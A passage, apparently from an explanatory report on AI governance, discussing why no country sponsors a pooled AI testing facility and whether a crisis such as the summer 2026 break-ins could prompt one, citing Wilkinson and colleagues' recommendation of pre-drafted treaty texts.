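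These explanations suggest that the idea lacks a sponsor more than it faces organised opposition. The United States, Britain and the EU each have a different reason to be content with what they have. Kenya or Estonia might welcome a shared tester but would struggle to launch one alone. Canada, Germany and Australia would be the most plausible founders, because they have enough money to start a small facility and no privileged access to American models to protect, but none has shown any interest in doing so.

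### Would a crisis change this?

Wilkinson and colleagues think it might take a disaster to get governments to cooperate. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher banking rules. In both cases experts had understood the risks long before governments acted.

The break-ins of summer 2026 were a mild version of such a crisis. By the end of November they had contributed to the September appeal, the Paris call, a voluntary accord at the White House and Australia's planned law. Yet governments mostly turned to what they already had: their own institutes and laws, and companies' promises.

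This roughly fits Wilkinson and colleagues' finding that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions and expertise, because building new ones takes too long. They therefore recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty texts in advance. They also want national AI institutes to have formal emergency powers, which would make those institutes even harder to replace. If a much worse incident happened next year, a pooled facility would have a chance only if somebody had already written its founding agreement.
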